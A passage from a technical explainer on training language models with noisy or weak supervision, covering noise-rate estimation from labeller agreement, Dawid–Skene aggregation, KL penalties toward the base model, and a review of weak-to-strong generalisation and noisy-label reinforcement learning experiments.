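In the example, A is 0.775 and G is 0.665, so a = 0.44/0.55 = 0.80, the correct value. This formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects a count for the errors of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general form, which allows different error rates on positive and negative cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and shortens it by building the calibration set adaptively.

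*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes how the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. An error of 0.01 in G changes the estimate by 0.018 when A = 0.775 and by 0.10 when A = 0.55. An overconfident base model also biases the estimate by inflating A, which makes the labels look worse than they are.

Shared errors do more damage. Suppose the label accuracy is still 0.80, but the base model and the supervisor are both wrong on 7.25% of questions instead of the 4.5% expected if their errors were independent. G rises to 0.72, which raises the estimate of a to 0.90 and lowers β from 0.72 to 0.46. The developer then trusts the labels too much, and the student ends up undecided on the disputed question instead of giving A a probability of 0.69.

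The overlap needed for this corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16 between the two sources' errors. The table applies the formula to larger and smaller correlations, with the labels' true accuracy fixed at 0.80.

| Error correlation | Agreement G | Estimated label accuracy | β for Objective A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.07 | 0.688 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
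| 0.21 | 0.735 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 0.39 | 0.795 | 1.04 | none |

Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, and 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. The correlation among Kohli's nine models was 0.39, which would push the estimate above 100%. An estimate that high is clearly wrong, whereas 0.93 could be mistaken for a good result. Measuring the correlation requires some trusted labels, but they needn't be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the measured correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

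### Several labellers and no answer key

With a third source, we can estimate every source's accuracy from agreement rates alone. For two answers and symmetric errors, let b = 2a − 1 for a source with accuracy a, so that b is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Under conditional independence, 2G − 1 for a pair with agreement rate G equals the product of the two sources' b values. Suppose the base model and the first supervisor agree on 66.5% of questions, the base model and a second supervisor on 61%, and the two supervisors on 62%. The three products are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.24. The base model's b² is then 0.33 × 0.22/0.24 = 0.3025, which gives b = 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.775. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 for the first and second supervisors. Replacing every accuracy a with 1 − a would leave the agreement rates unchanged, so we have to assume that the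 sources are better than chance.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) makes the same independence assumption and suggests that advisers who didn't communicate, or algorithms with different design principles, might nearly satisfy it. Here the developer can also check the assumption against the base model's average confidence, which is a separate estimate of its accuracy. If the average confidence is 0.775 and the agreement rates imply an accuracy of 0.90, either the base model is badly calibrated or some sources share errors.

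*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for any number of labellers and answers. It was developed for patient records, where the true value is often unavailable. The method gives each labeller a noise matrix and alternates between two steps. One step uses the current matrices and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer to each question. The other recalculates each labeller's error rates, weighting the possible answers to each question by those probabilities. The method commonly starts from the majority answer to each question.

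For example, suppose three labellers have estimated accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and answers A and B are equally likely beforehand. If the first labeller says A and the others say B, the odds of A are 4 × 3/7 × 2/3 = 1.14, for a probability of 0.53. The first labeller is then credited with 0.53 of a correct answer, and the others with 0.47 each. Averaging these credits over all questions gives new accuracies, and the process repeats until the accuracies stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed labels most probable.

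A developer can add the base model to this method by using p0 as the prior for each question. The Bayes' rule step then produces exactly the posterior that the student should learn, and one supervisor is enough to estimate ε. With the easy and hard questions, starting from ε = 0.30, the first three rounds give 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and the estimate converges to the correct value of 0.20.

The more elaborate method fails badly if the supervisor and the base model find the same questions hard. When the supervisor is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, the true noise rate is still 0.20, but the estimate settles at about 0.06. The simple agreement formula gives 0.10 for the same labels. The more elaborate method does worse because it relies mostly on questions where the base model is nearly certain, and the supervisor rarely errs on those.

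Kohli tested this kind of failure on a real panel of nine model judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges with the same error rates would have been. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap on any of the four datasets, even with access to the correct labels. On another dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes models that explicitly represent the dependence between judges. It also proves that weighted voting can fall short of the best possible rule when judges influence one another or share hidden causes of error.

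Repeated labels also make estimates look more precise than they are. If ten judges label the same 100 questions, the sample size for a noise rate is closer to 100 than to 1,000. Hossain and colleagues compared two responses on repeated samples of 100 pairs from one benchmark category. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

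Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* that combining clean and unlabelled questions worked better than using either alone. Their method alternates between the same two steps, but it uses the classifiers' full probabilities instead of their chosen answers and holds the known answers fixed. With 20, 50 or 100 clean labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, it reduced the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.1 compared with clean labels alone. The tasks ranged from hospital records to toxic comments. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that classifiers' scores are independent within each class, though the method they tested doesn't require this.

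### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Without a prior or a second source, weak labels don't determine even a single noise rate. Suppose 74% of the labels on a group of similar questions are A. The true share of As could be 74% with no noise, 80% with a noise rate of 0.1, or 90% with a noise rate of 0.2. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the same problem for noise matrices, where many combinations of matrix and true probabilities fit the same labels. Its solution assumes that the data contain some unmistakable examples of every class. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) reports an alternative from earlier work, which is to use at least three informative labels per question, but notes that each labeller's noise matrix must also satisfy a condition.

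In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai show that the ambiguity can reverse a decision. Their example uses three fair coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so training on the first supervisor teaches it to answer 2u + z. The correct answer is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other.

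The questions, the labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds. In the first world, the student's mean squared error is 4.25 and the first supervisor's is 3.25, so the developer should use the supervisor directly. In the second, the errors are 8.25 and 11.25, so the developer should train the student. The best weights for combining the two supervisors also swap, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Any procedure that uses no clean labels will choose wrongly between student and supervisor at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however many unlabelled questions it has.

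The labels alone can't separate the truth from an error that all supervisors share, because adding some quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. A trustworthy prior about the truth would separate them, but the developer needs clean labels to find out whether the prior is trustworthy.

A few clean labels may be enough. Li and Cai prove that the number needed to decide whether training helps quadruples when the gain or loss from training is halved. In their simulations, about 100 to 110 clean labels kept the chance of any wrong decision to 10% when all the decisions depended on the same unknown, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When each decision depended on a different unknown, the number of labels rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. When n clean labels are used to choose weights for m supervisors, the expected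 loss from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n, regardless of the size of the student's representation.

These results assume squared loss and a student whose predictions are a linear function of its training labels. Ridge regression on a frozen pretrained representation qualifies, but ordinary fine-tuning qualifies only in the linear approximation. A nonzero starting point, such as a pretrained prior, adds an offset that needs separate treatment. Tuning β separately for each set of labels also breaks the linearity assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the sweep in this procedure. All the experiments use synthetic data. The figure of about 100 labels is therefore encouraging for a language model, but it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and may not hold.

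### Scoring individual labels

Some clean labels from a related task can make it possible to estimate a separate noise rate for every label. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to predict whether a weak label is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer. For general-knowledge questions, the network was trained on MMLU and then scored weak labels on other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, it was also trained and applied on different benchmarks, while for chess it scored new puzzles from the same collection it was trained on.

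The table gives its performance. Purity is the share of correct labels among those the method kept for training.

| Task | AUC | Calibration error | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.92 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |

The study then fine-tuned students on the highest-scoring labels. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy on general knowledge rose from 79.4% before fine-tuning to 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with the highest-scoring ones and 87.0% with correct labels. On chess, accuracy was 44.1% with the highest-scoring labels, 38.1% with random weak labels and 39.9% with the dataset's own answers. The results were weaker in another model family, where the largest student reached 41.5% on chess with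 the highest-scoring labels and 54.5% with the dataset's answers.

A trust score is an estimate of 1 − ε(x), so in Objective A it could set β for each question. A score of 0.9 implies a β of 0.46, and a score of 0.7 implies 1.18. The study instead used the scores to filter labels, which is cruder than Bayes' rule because a label with a 70% chance of being right is still evidence. Filtering also changed the mix of questions. The retained chess puzzles were easier than average, although this explained part of the gain only for smaller students. Setting β from the scores would require them to be well calibrated. In mathematics, the calibration error was 0.11, so labels scored 0.90 might be right only 79% of the time, in which case β should be 0.75 instead of 0.46.

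The study also gives a rule for choosing a cut-off with a small clean set. For n clean examples above the cut-off, of which a share r have wrong weak labels, the true noise rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer picks the lowest cut-off for which this bound stays below a target. In the study's example, with a target of 10% noise, the rule kept 16.1% of the labels, and their actual noise rate was below the target. The rule is conservative with few clean examples. At δ = 0.05, 200 examples above the cut-off add 8.7 percentage points to the observed rate, so no more than two of them could be wrong. The guarantee also applies to a cut-off fixed in advance, and trying many cut-offs weakens it.

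The method needs a labelled source set with the same type of question and answer as the target set. Scores transferred well between multiple-choice benchmarks but became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess.

### Sweeping around the starting value

For an estimated noise rate of 0.20, the starting value of β for Objective A is 0.72. Doubling and halving it twice gives a sweep of 0.18, 0.36, 0.72, 1.44 and 2.88. This is wider than the uncertainty in ε requires, because the formula for β treats every question separately. β should be smaller if the base model repeats errors across questions, and larger if the supervisor does. If the best student uses the smallest or largest β in the sweep, the developer should extend the sweep. The developer should also compare the students with the base model and the supervisor, since the best student may be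 worse than one of them.

Accuracy on 100 clean questions is a coarse measure for choosing β. Suppose two students give different answers to 10 of them, and one student is right on 7. If the students were equally good, that student would do at least this well 17% of the time. Log loss is more sensitive to β, as the example with easy and hard questions showed, because it uses the students' probabilities as well as their answers. When neither measure shows a clear difference, the starting value is a sensible default. Hossain and colleagues found something similar when they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among voting rules. Their selector chose plain majority voting on all eight of the factuality datasets they transferred it to, and they describe the selector as a safeguard rather than a replacement for that default.

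The winning student's score on the selection set is biased upward. If five equally good students had scores with independent errors and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by almost 5 points on average. Students from the same sweep make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but an unbiased estimate still requires clean questions that the developer hasn't used before.

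### Signs that the penalty is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide a badly chosen β, because the base model and the label agree on most questions. In the example, they conflict on 335 of 1,000 questions. On these, the base model is right 46% of the time, the label 54%, and the Bayesian student 76%. The penalty is too weak if the student nearly always matches the label on these questions, which puts its accuracy close to 54%, and too strong if it nearly always matches the base model. Only about 33 of 100 randomly chosen clean labels would fall on conflicts, so it makes sense to collect extra clean labels there, as long as the developer doesn't also use them to estimate the overall noise rate.

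Another sign is that the student agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. On new questions, if the two models' errors are independent, the formula for G predicts that a student that is 85% accurate and a supervisor that is 80% accurate will agree 71% of the time. Even a perfect student would agree only 80% of the time, so agreement of 83% means that the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. It may have learned them from the labels or already made them after pretraining, and the base model's agreement with the supervisor helps to distinguish the two. The test doesn't work on the training questions, because even the correct posterior follows many individual labels there and agrees with 88.5% of them in the example.

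The developer can also track the student's KL divergence from the base model during training. If the divergence keeps rising after clean accuracy has peaked, the student is still fitting the labels without getting closer to the truth, and the developer should stop earlier or raise β. The posterior gives a rough idea of how far the student should move. In the example, the average KL(q‖p0) on the training questions is 0.11 nats for the Bayesian student and 0.71 for one that has fully adopted the labels. A student can be right to move further than the posterior when many labels support a shared rule, as in the chess questions with unfamiliar notation, but then its accuracy on clean questions should rise with the divergence.

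## What experiments with language models show

A direct test of the theory would fine-tune several students from the same base model, each with a different β, on labels from a weak supervisor whose noise rate had been measured. Researchers would then check whether the student that does best on clean questions has a β close to the value the noise rate implies, and repeat the test with more and less accurate supervisors. Under Objective A with two answers and a reward of 1 for matching the label, the best β should rise from about 0.46 at a noise rate of 0.1 to about 2.47 at 0.4, apart from corrections for shared parameters. No known experiment runs this test with a KL penalty toward the base model, though one may exist.

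Researchers have tested many related methods, including some that use no anchor and others that keep the student close to its own current answers or to the supervisor's probabilities. The results are relevant to parts of the Bayesian account, such as the claim that systematic errors do more damage than random ones, but they can't confirm the formulas for β.

### Weak labels with no penalty

Burns and colleagues experimented in 2023 with base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions converted to a yes-or-no format, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. With plain fine-tuning, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap on the language questions even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more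 than 50%. On chess, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the preference task, it was usually about 10%.

Many of these students trained for too long. On the language questions, stopping each run at its best accuracy on clean test labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by 10 points over stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the clean-label ceiling is 80%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. On the preference task, the gain over the end of training was about 5 points of PGR. A developer couldn't use this stopping rule because it requires the test answers. But the result is relevant to the Bayesian account, because a student that stops early usually stays closer to its pretrained weights. Some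 intermediate distance from the base model was better than the distance that best fitted the weak labels. The result doesn't show whether the best distance depends on the noise rate.

On the chess puzzles, some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than they had been before fine-tuning. The base models had seen chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles, and the larger ones solved more. Plain fine-tuning corresponds to β = 0, but Bayes' rule implies a large β when the labels are much less reliable than the base model. A strong enough penalty would at least have preserved the base model's accuracy.

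*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) includes a similar case with random errors. Three models were fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation after 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels were corrupted. Sentiment labels were switched between positive and negative, answers were replaced with another question's answer, and translations were replaced with an unrelated sentence. The table gives results for the two newer models, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Sentiment classification is scored by accuracy, question answering by word overlap with the correct answer (F1), and translation by similarity to a reference translation (BLEU).

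| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, sentiment | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, sentiment | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2, questions | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2, questions | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2, translation | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
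| Llama-2, translation | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning on sentiment labels, 40% of them flipped, lowered Qwen2's accuracy from 70.0% to 57.7%. A Bayesian learner should have improved, because even at this noise rate each label adds an average of 0.08 nats of evidence for the correct rule over the reversed one. At that rate, 100 labels would favour the correct rule by more than 3,000 to 1. Qwen2 evidently didn't combine its labels in this way.

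The starting scores are a poor guide to what the models knew. Llama-2 scored 1.1% on a task with two possible answers, probably because it rarely replied in the required format, and Qwen2's 70.0% may also understate what it knew. Llama-2 also answered questions much better with 40% of the labels wrong than with 30%, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

Translation suffered least in these two models. The formula for many possible answers predicts this, because when the wrong labels are unrelated sentences, no particular wrong translation comes up often. But the wrong answers in the question-answering task were also random, and scores there fell sharply, so the number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation.

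### Errors that a student can copy

The most relevant evidence on label noise comes from an appendix in which Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed the pattern of its errors. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. In this case the student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

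They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student now scored well above the accuracy of its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before they added the errors, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

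These results support the distinction between random and systematic errors, and they show why a single noise rate can't determine the right penalty. They don't test the role of the pretrained prior, because the classifiers' predictions contained no information about the answers before training.

The pattern of errors also mattered in full fine-tuning. In different versions, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, random questions, or the questions on which the model trained on clean labels was least confident. All the label sets were equally accurate, but the students' results varied widely. Students learned the error on long questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

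In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence after each question saying that they thought the answer was correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. For students trained with a loss that reinforces their own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. Repeating the opinion in the prompt fits every label, while the true answers do not, so a student that assumes independent errors learns the wrong rule, as it did with the supervisor that always preferred longer answers.

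Real supervisors fell between these extremes. Students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is compatible with larger models having a stronger prior, but it might also mean that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict.

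Realistic label errors also seem to harm other language models more than artificial errors do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work from 2022 in which BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse when the noise depended on the question.

### Regularisers without a prior on answers

Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from general-purpose regularisation, which might be expected to help if staying close to the base model does. They tried stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights in place and trains only a small, restricted correction to them, didn't help at any of the sizes they tried.

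These experiments are weak tests of a KL penalty. Weight decay pulls the student's weights toward zero rather than toward the base model's weights, and dropout doesn't pull them toward any particular values. LoRA restricts training to low-rank changes, but a low-rank change can still reverse an answer. Burns and colleagues also say that they didn't tune each method optimally, and that their students tended to be bad at imitating weak labels, so regularisation could matter more where students can fit those labels well. A KL penalty has the most room to help when students can fit the labels, and these null results provide little evidence about that case.

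Other evidence is mixed on whether LoRA is more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2 trained on sentiment labels with 40% flipped reached 75.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found methods like LoRA generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.

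Another approach changes the loss. With two possible answers and ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the student's log-odds has size 1 − q, where q is the student's probability for the given label. Replacing the loss −ln q with 1 − q changes this size to q(1 − q). The gradient then falls from 0.9 to 0.09 at q = 0.1, and from nearly 1 to about 0.001 at q = 0.001, so labels to which the student assigns very low probability have almost no effect on it.

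*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) analyses fine-tuning losses that are general functions of the label's probability. In its derivation, which includes a label-noise rate, the harm from a wrong label depends on the slope of the loss at the probability the student gives that label. For a student that gives all tokens equal probability, the difference in harm between two losses is proportional to the noise rate and to the difference in their slopes.

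Such losses are compatible with the Bayesian account because they protect confident beliefs from single labels, but they don't implement it. Under Bayes' rule, each independent label shifts the log-odds by the same amount however confident the student is, so enough labels can correct a confident mistake. With a loss of 1 − q, a correct label has almost no effect when the student is confidently wrong. The protection also depends on the student's current probabilities, which change during training, rather than on the base model's. Burns and colleagues tested generalised cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss that lies between −ln q and 1 − q, and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy.

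### Anchoring the student to its own answers

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language questions with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student with cross-entropy on a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's answer rose from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

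The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

The blend resembles the target in Objective C, which mixes the label with the base model's probabilities, and a weight of 0.75 would correspond to β = 3. Here, however, the label is mixed with the student's own current answer, which can change during training. Suppose the student currently favours A and the weak label gives B a probability of 0.8. With equal weights, the target for A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so training on this question still favours A. Once the weight on the student's answer reaches one half, the target never favours the other answer, however reliable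 the supervisor is. The labels can still change the student's answer early in training, or through training on other questions.

The success of this loss supports the general idea of giving a strong model's own answers some weight against the labels. It doesn't support setting that weight from the noise rate, which the method doesn't use. The loss also relies on the researchers having balanced the yes and no answers in the data, which Bayes' rule would have to include as separate information. This balance let them set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, to stop the student from answering yes to everything.

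Another of their methods comes closer to the posterior. It multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's, rescales the products to sum to one, and trains the student on the result. If the student's probabilities came from the frozen base model, this would be Bayes' rule for soft labels. In preliminary experiments, training on these products consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product gave no improvement.

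The moving anchor may explain both results. With product targets, as with training through a noise matrix, each further step on the same label has the effect of new evidence, so the student moves past the posterior. With the geometric mean, the target stops moving only when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's, which is also the endpoint of plain cross-entropy training on soft labels. Using the frozen base model's probabilities as the anchor would remove the problem in both cases, but Burns and colleagues don't report trying it.

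*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* later compared several of these methods on Qwen-14B, an open-weight model from 2023. The supervisors were GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of SciQ and two reading comprehension datasets, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Product targets | Confidence loss | Selective method | Clean labels |
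|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

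Product targets beat plain fine-tuning in five of the six cases, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. This is the closest to a direct test of the Bayesian combination, and the result is encouraging. The exception is BoolQ with labels from GPT-2, where both product targets and the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Both methods reinforce the student's existing predictions, so they may lower accuracy when those predictions are poor. The main comparison doesn't include Qwen-14B's accuracy before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether any student became more accurate than both its supervisor and the pretrained model.

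The selective method replaces some weak labels with the student's own answers. The researchers first train Qwen-14B to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using the correct answers to ARC, another set of science questions. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

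This is close to the rule of following whichever source is more likely to be right. But that rule would put the threshold near the supervisor's accuracy, about 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for Qwen-1.8B, while the study used 0.8 for both. Comparing several thresholds for each supervisor would have been a simple test of the Bayesian prediction.

The selective method had the highest accuracy in every row, but it also used clean labels from ARC, which plain fine-tuning didn't. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, training a student on the ARC labels and the weak labels together, without selection, produced 1.9 of the 2.5 points gained on SciQ, 1.7 of the 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of the 2.5 on CosmosQA. Selecting and smoothing labels therefore added between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

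Its estimates of what the model knows also became less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, their AUC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.64 on Winogrande, a commonsense test, and 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is slightly worse than chance. Training on GSM8K raised the AUC there to only 0.69. A developer who needs to know where the base model is reliable would probably need some clean labels from the same task. The trust scores from *Trust Functions*, which apply to the supervisor, have the same limitation.

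### Forward and reverse KL toward the supervisor

Some methods replace cross-entropy with a KL divergence between the student and the weak supervisor. This divergence is easy to confuse with a KL penalty toward the base model, because papers use "forward" and "reverse" for both. If s is the supervisor's distribution over answers and q is the student's, forward KL is KL(s‖q) and reverse KL is KL(q‖s). Forward KL gives the same student as cross-entropy on soft labels, since the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on q.

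Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, compared forward and reverse KL on GPT-2 models of four sizes. The task was to predict which of two replies people had chosen, in one dataset on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. They trained each student on 4,000 weak labels for one pass and repeated every run three times. Reverse KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 combinations of models and data. They also tested reverse cross-entropy, −Σ q(y) ln s(y), which matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

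Reverse KL also beat plain fine-tuning in the Qwen-14B experiments in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by 0.4 to 2.1 points across all six cases.

The direction of the KL divergence matters even with only two answers. If a student can set its probabilities freely, both directions are smallest when the student exactly copies the supervisor, but the two losses take it there by different paths. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the student's log-odds for A downward when the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.3.

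| Student's probability for A | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The two losses produce almost the same gradient when the student is undecided, but when its confidence is 0.99, the gradient is about 13 times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL. A student that confidently disagrees with the supervisor therefore changes more slowly under reverse KL, and it may still disagree after one pass through the data. Yao and colleagues give the related explanation that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and give less weight to the rest.

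They also proved a guarantee for reverse KL. If the student trains only its last layer, and some setting of that layer gives exactly the right probabilities, then

KL(truth‖student) ≤ KL(truth‖supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor)

If a supervisor has a divergence of 0.5 from the truth and 0.1 from its student, the student's divergence from the truth is thus at most 0.4. The proof also requires that a blend of any two permitted students is itself a permitted student. These conditions are demanding, and in practice the student trained with a reverse loss matched or beat its supervisor in 10 of 12 settings. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise, and note that they tested only small models on two-answer tasks.

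These experiments contain no term for the base model, so they are compatible with the Bayesian account without testing it. But the connection is closer than it looks. Written out, reverse KL is

KL(q‖s) = −Σ q(y) ln s(y) + Σ q(y) ln q(y)

This is what Objective A minimises, apart from a constant, when the reward is ln s(y), β is 1 and the prior gives every answer the same probability. Adding −Σ q(y) ln p0(y) to the loss would restore the pretrained prior, and the optimum would then be the posterior for soft labels instead of a copy of the supervisor. Reverse cross-entropy also omits the Σ q ln q term, so its optimum puts all probability on the supervisor's most probable answer. Any benefit over ordinary cross-entropy must therefore come from how training approaches that optimum.

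### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers is closer in form to Objective A. The model writes several solutions to a problem and receives a reward of 1 for each one that ends in the recorded answer. If the recorded answer is wrong, the reward is a noisy label. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, includes a KL penalty from the student to a reference model.

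In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with between 10% and 90% of the answers corrupted. They distinguish wrong answers that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. A wrong answer that the model never produces can't mislead it. None of the model's solutions earns the reward, so they all count as equally good and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bayes' rule also leaves such an answer's probability at zero, but in ordinary fine-tuning every wrong label moves the model toward the wrong answer.

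Wasted problems still reduced the gains from training. The base model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. After training, it averaged 44.5% when 10% of the answers were unreachable in this way, 38.7% when 30% were, and 36.1% when 50% were.

With half the labels wrong, the model's accuracy on the mislabelled training problems at first rose almost as fast as on the correctly labelled ones, and only later fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, because learning to solve one problem correctly also helps with others. They derive a critical noise ratio below which the correct answer should keep gaining on the wrong label early in training:

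ρc = γGc / (γGc + Gn)

Here γ measures how much a training step on a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled one, and Gc and Gn are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong labels. If the two signals are equally strong, the critical ratio is one third when γ is 0.5 and one half when γ is 1. The derivation assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

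This formula has no KL term, but we can work out the direction of the penalty's effect for Objective A with two answers. Let L0 be the reference model's log-odds for the correct answer. Let d be the average reward advantage of the correct answer over the wrong one, counting the influence of other problems, so that d is negative when noise dominates. The student's log-odds then settle at

L0 + d/β

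The penalty limits how far training moves the student. It can't change the sign of d, which determines whether the student moves toward the correct answer or away from it. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, L0 is 2.20. With d = −0.5, the student then keeps the correct answer for any β above 0.23, whereas without a penalty it would eventually adopt the wrong one. The penalty therefore raises the amount of noise that training can tolerate if the reference model starts out right. If the reference model starts out wrong, the penalty makes it harder for good labels to correct the error.

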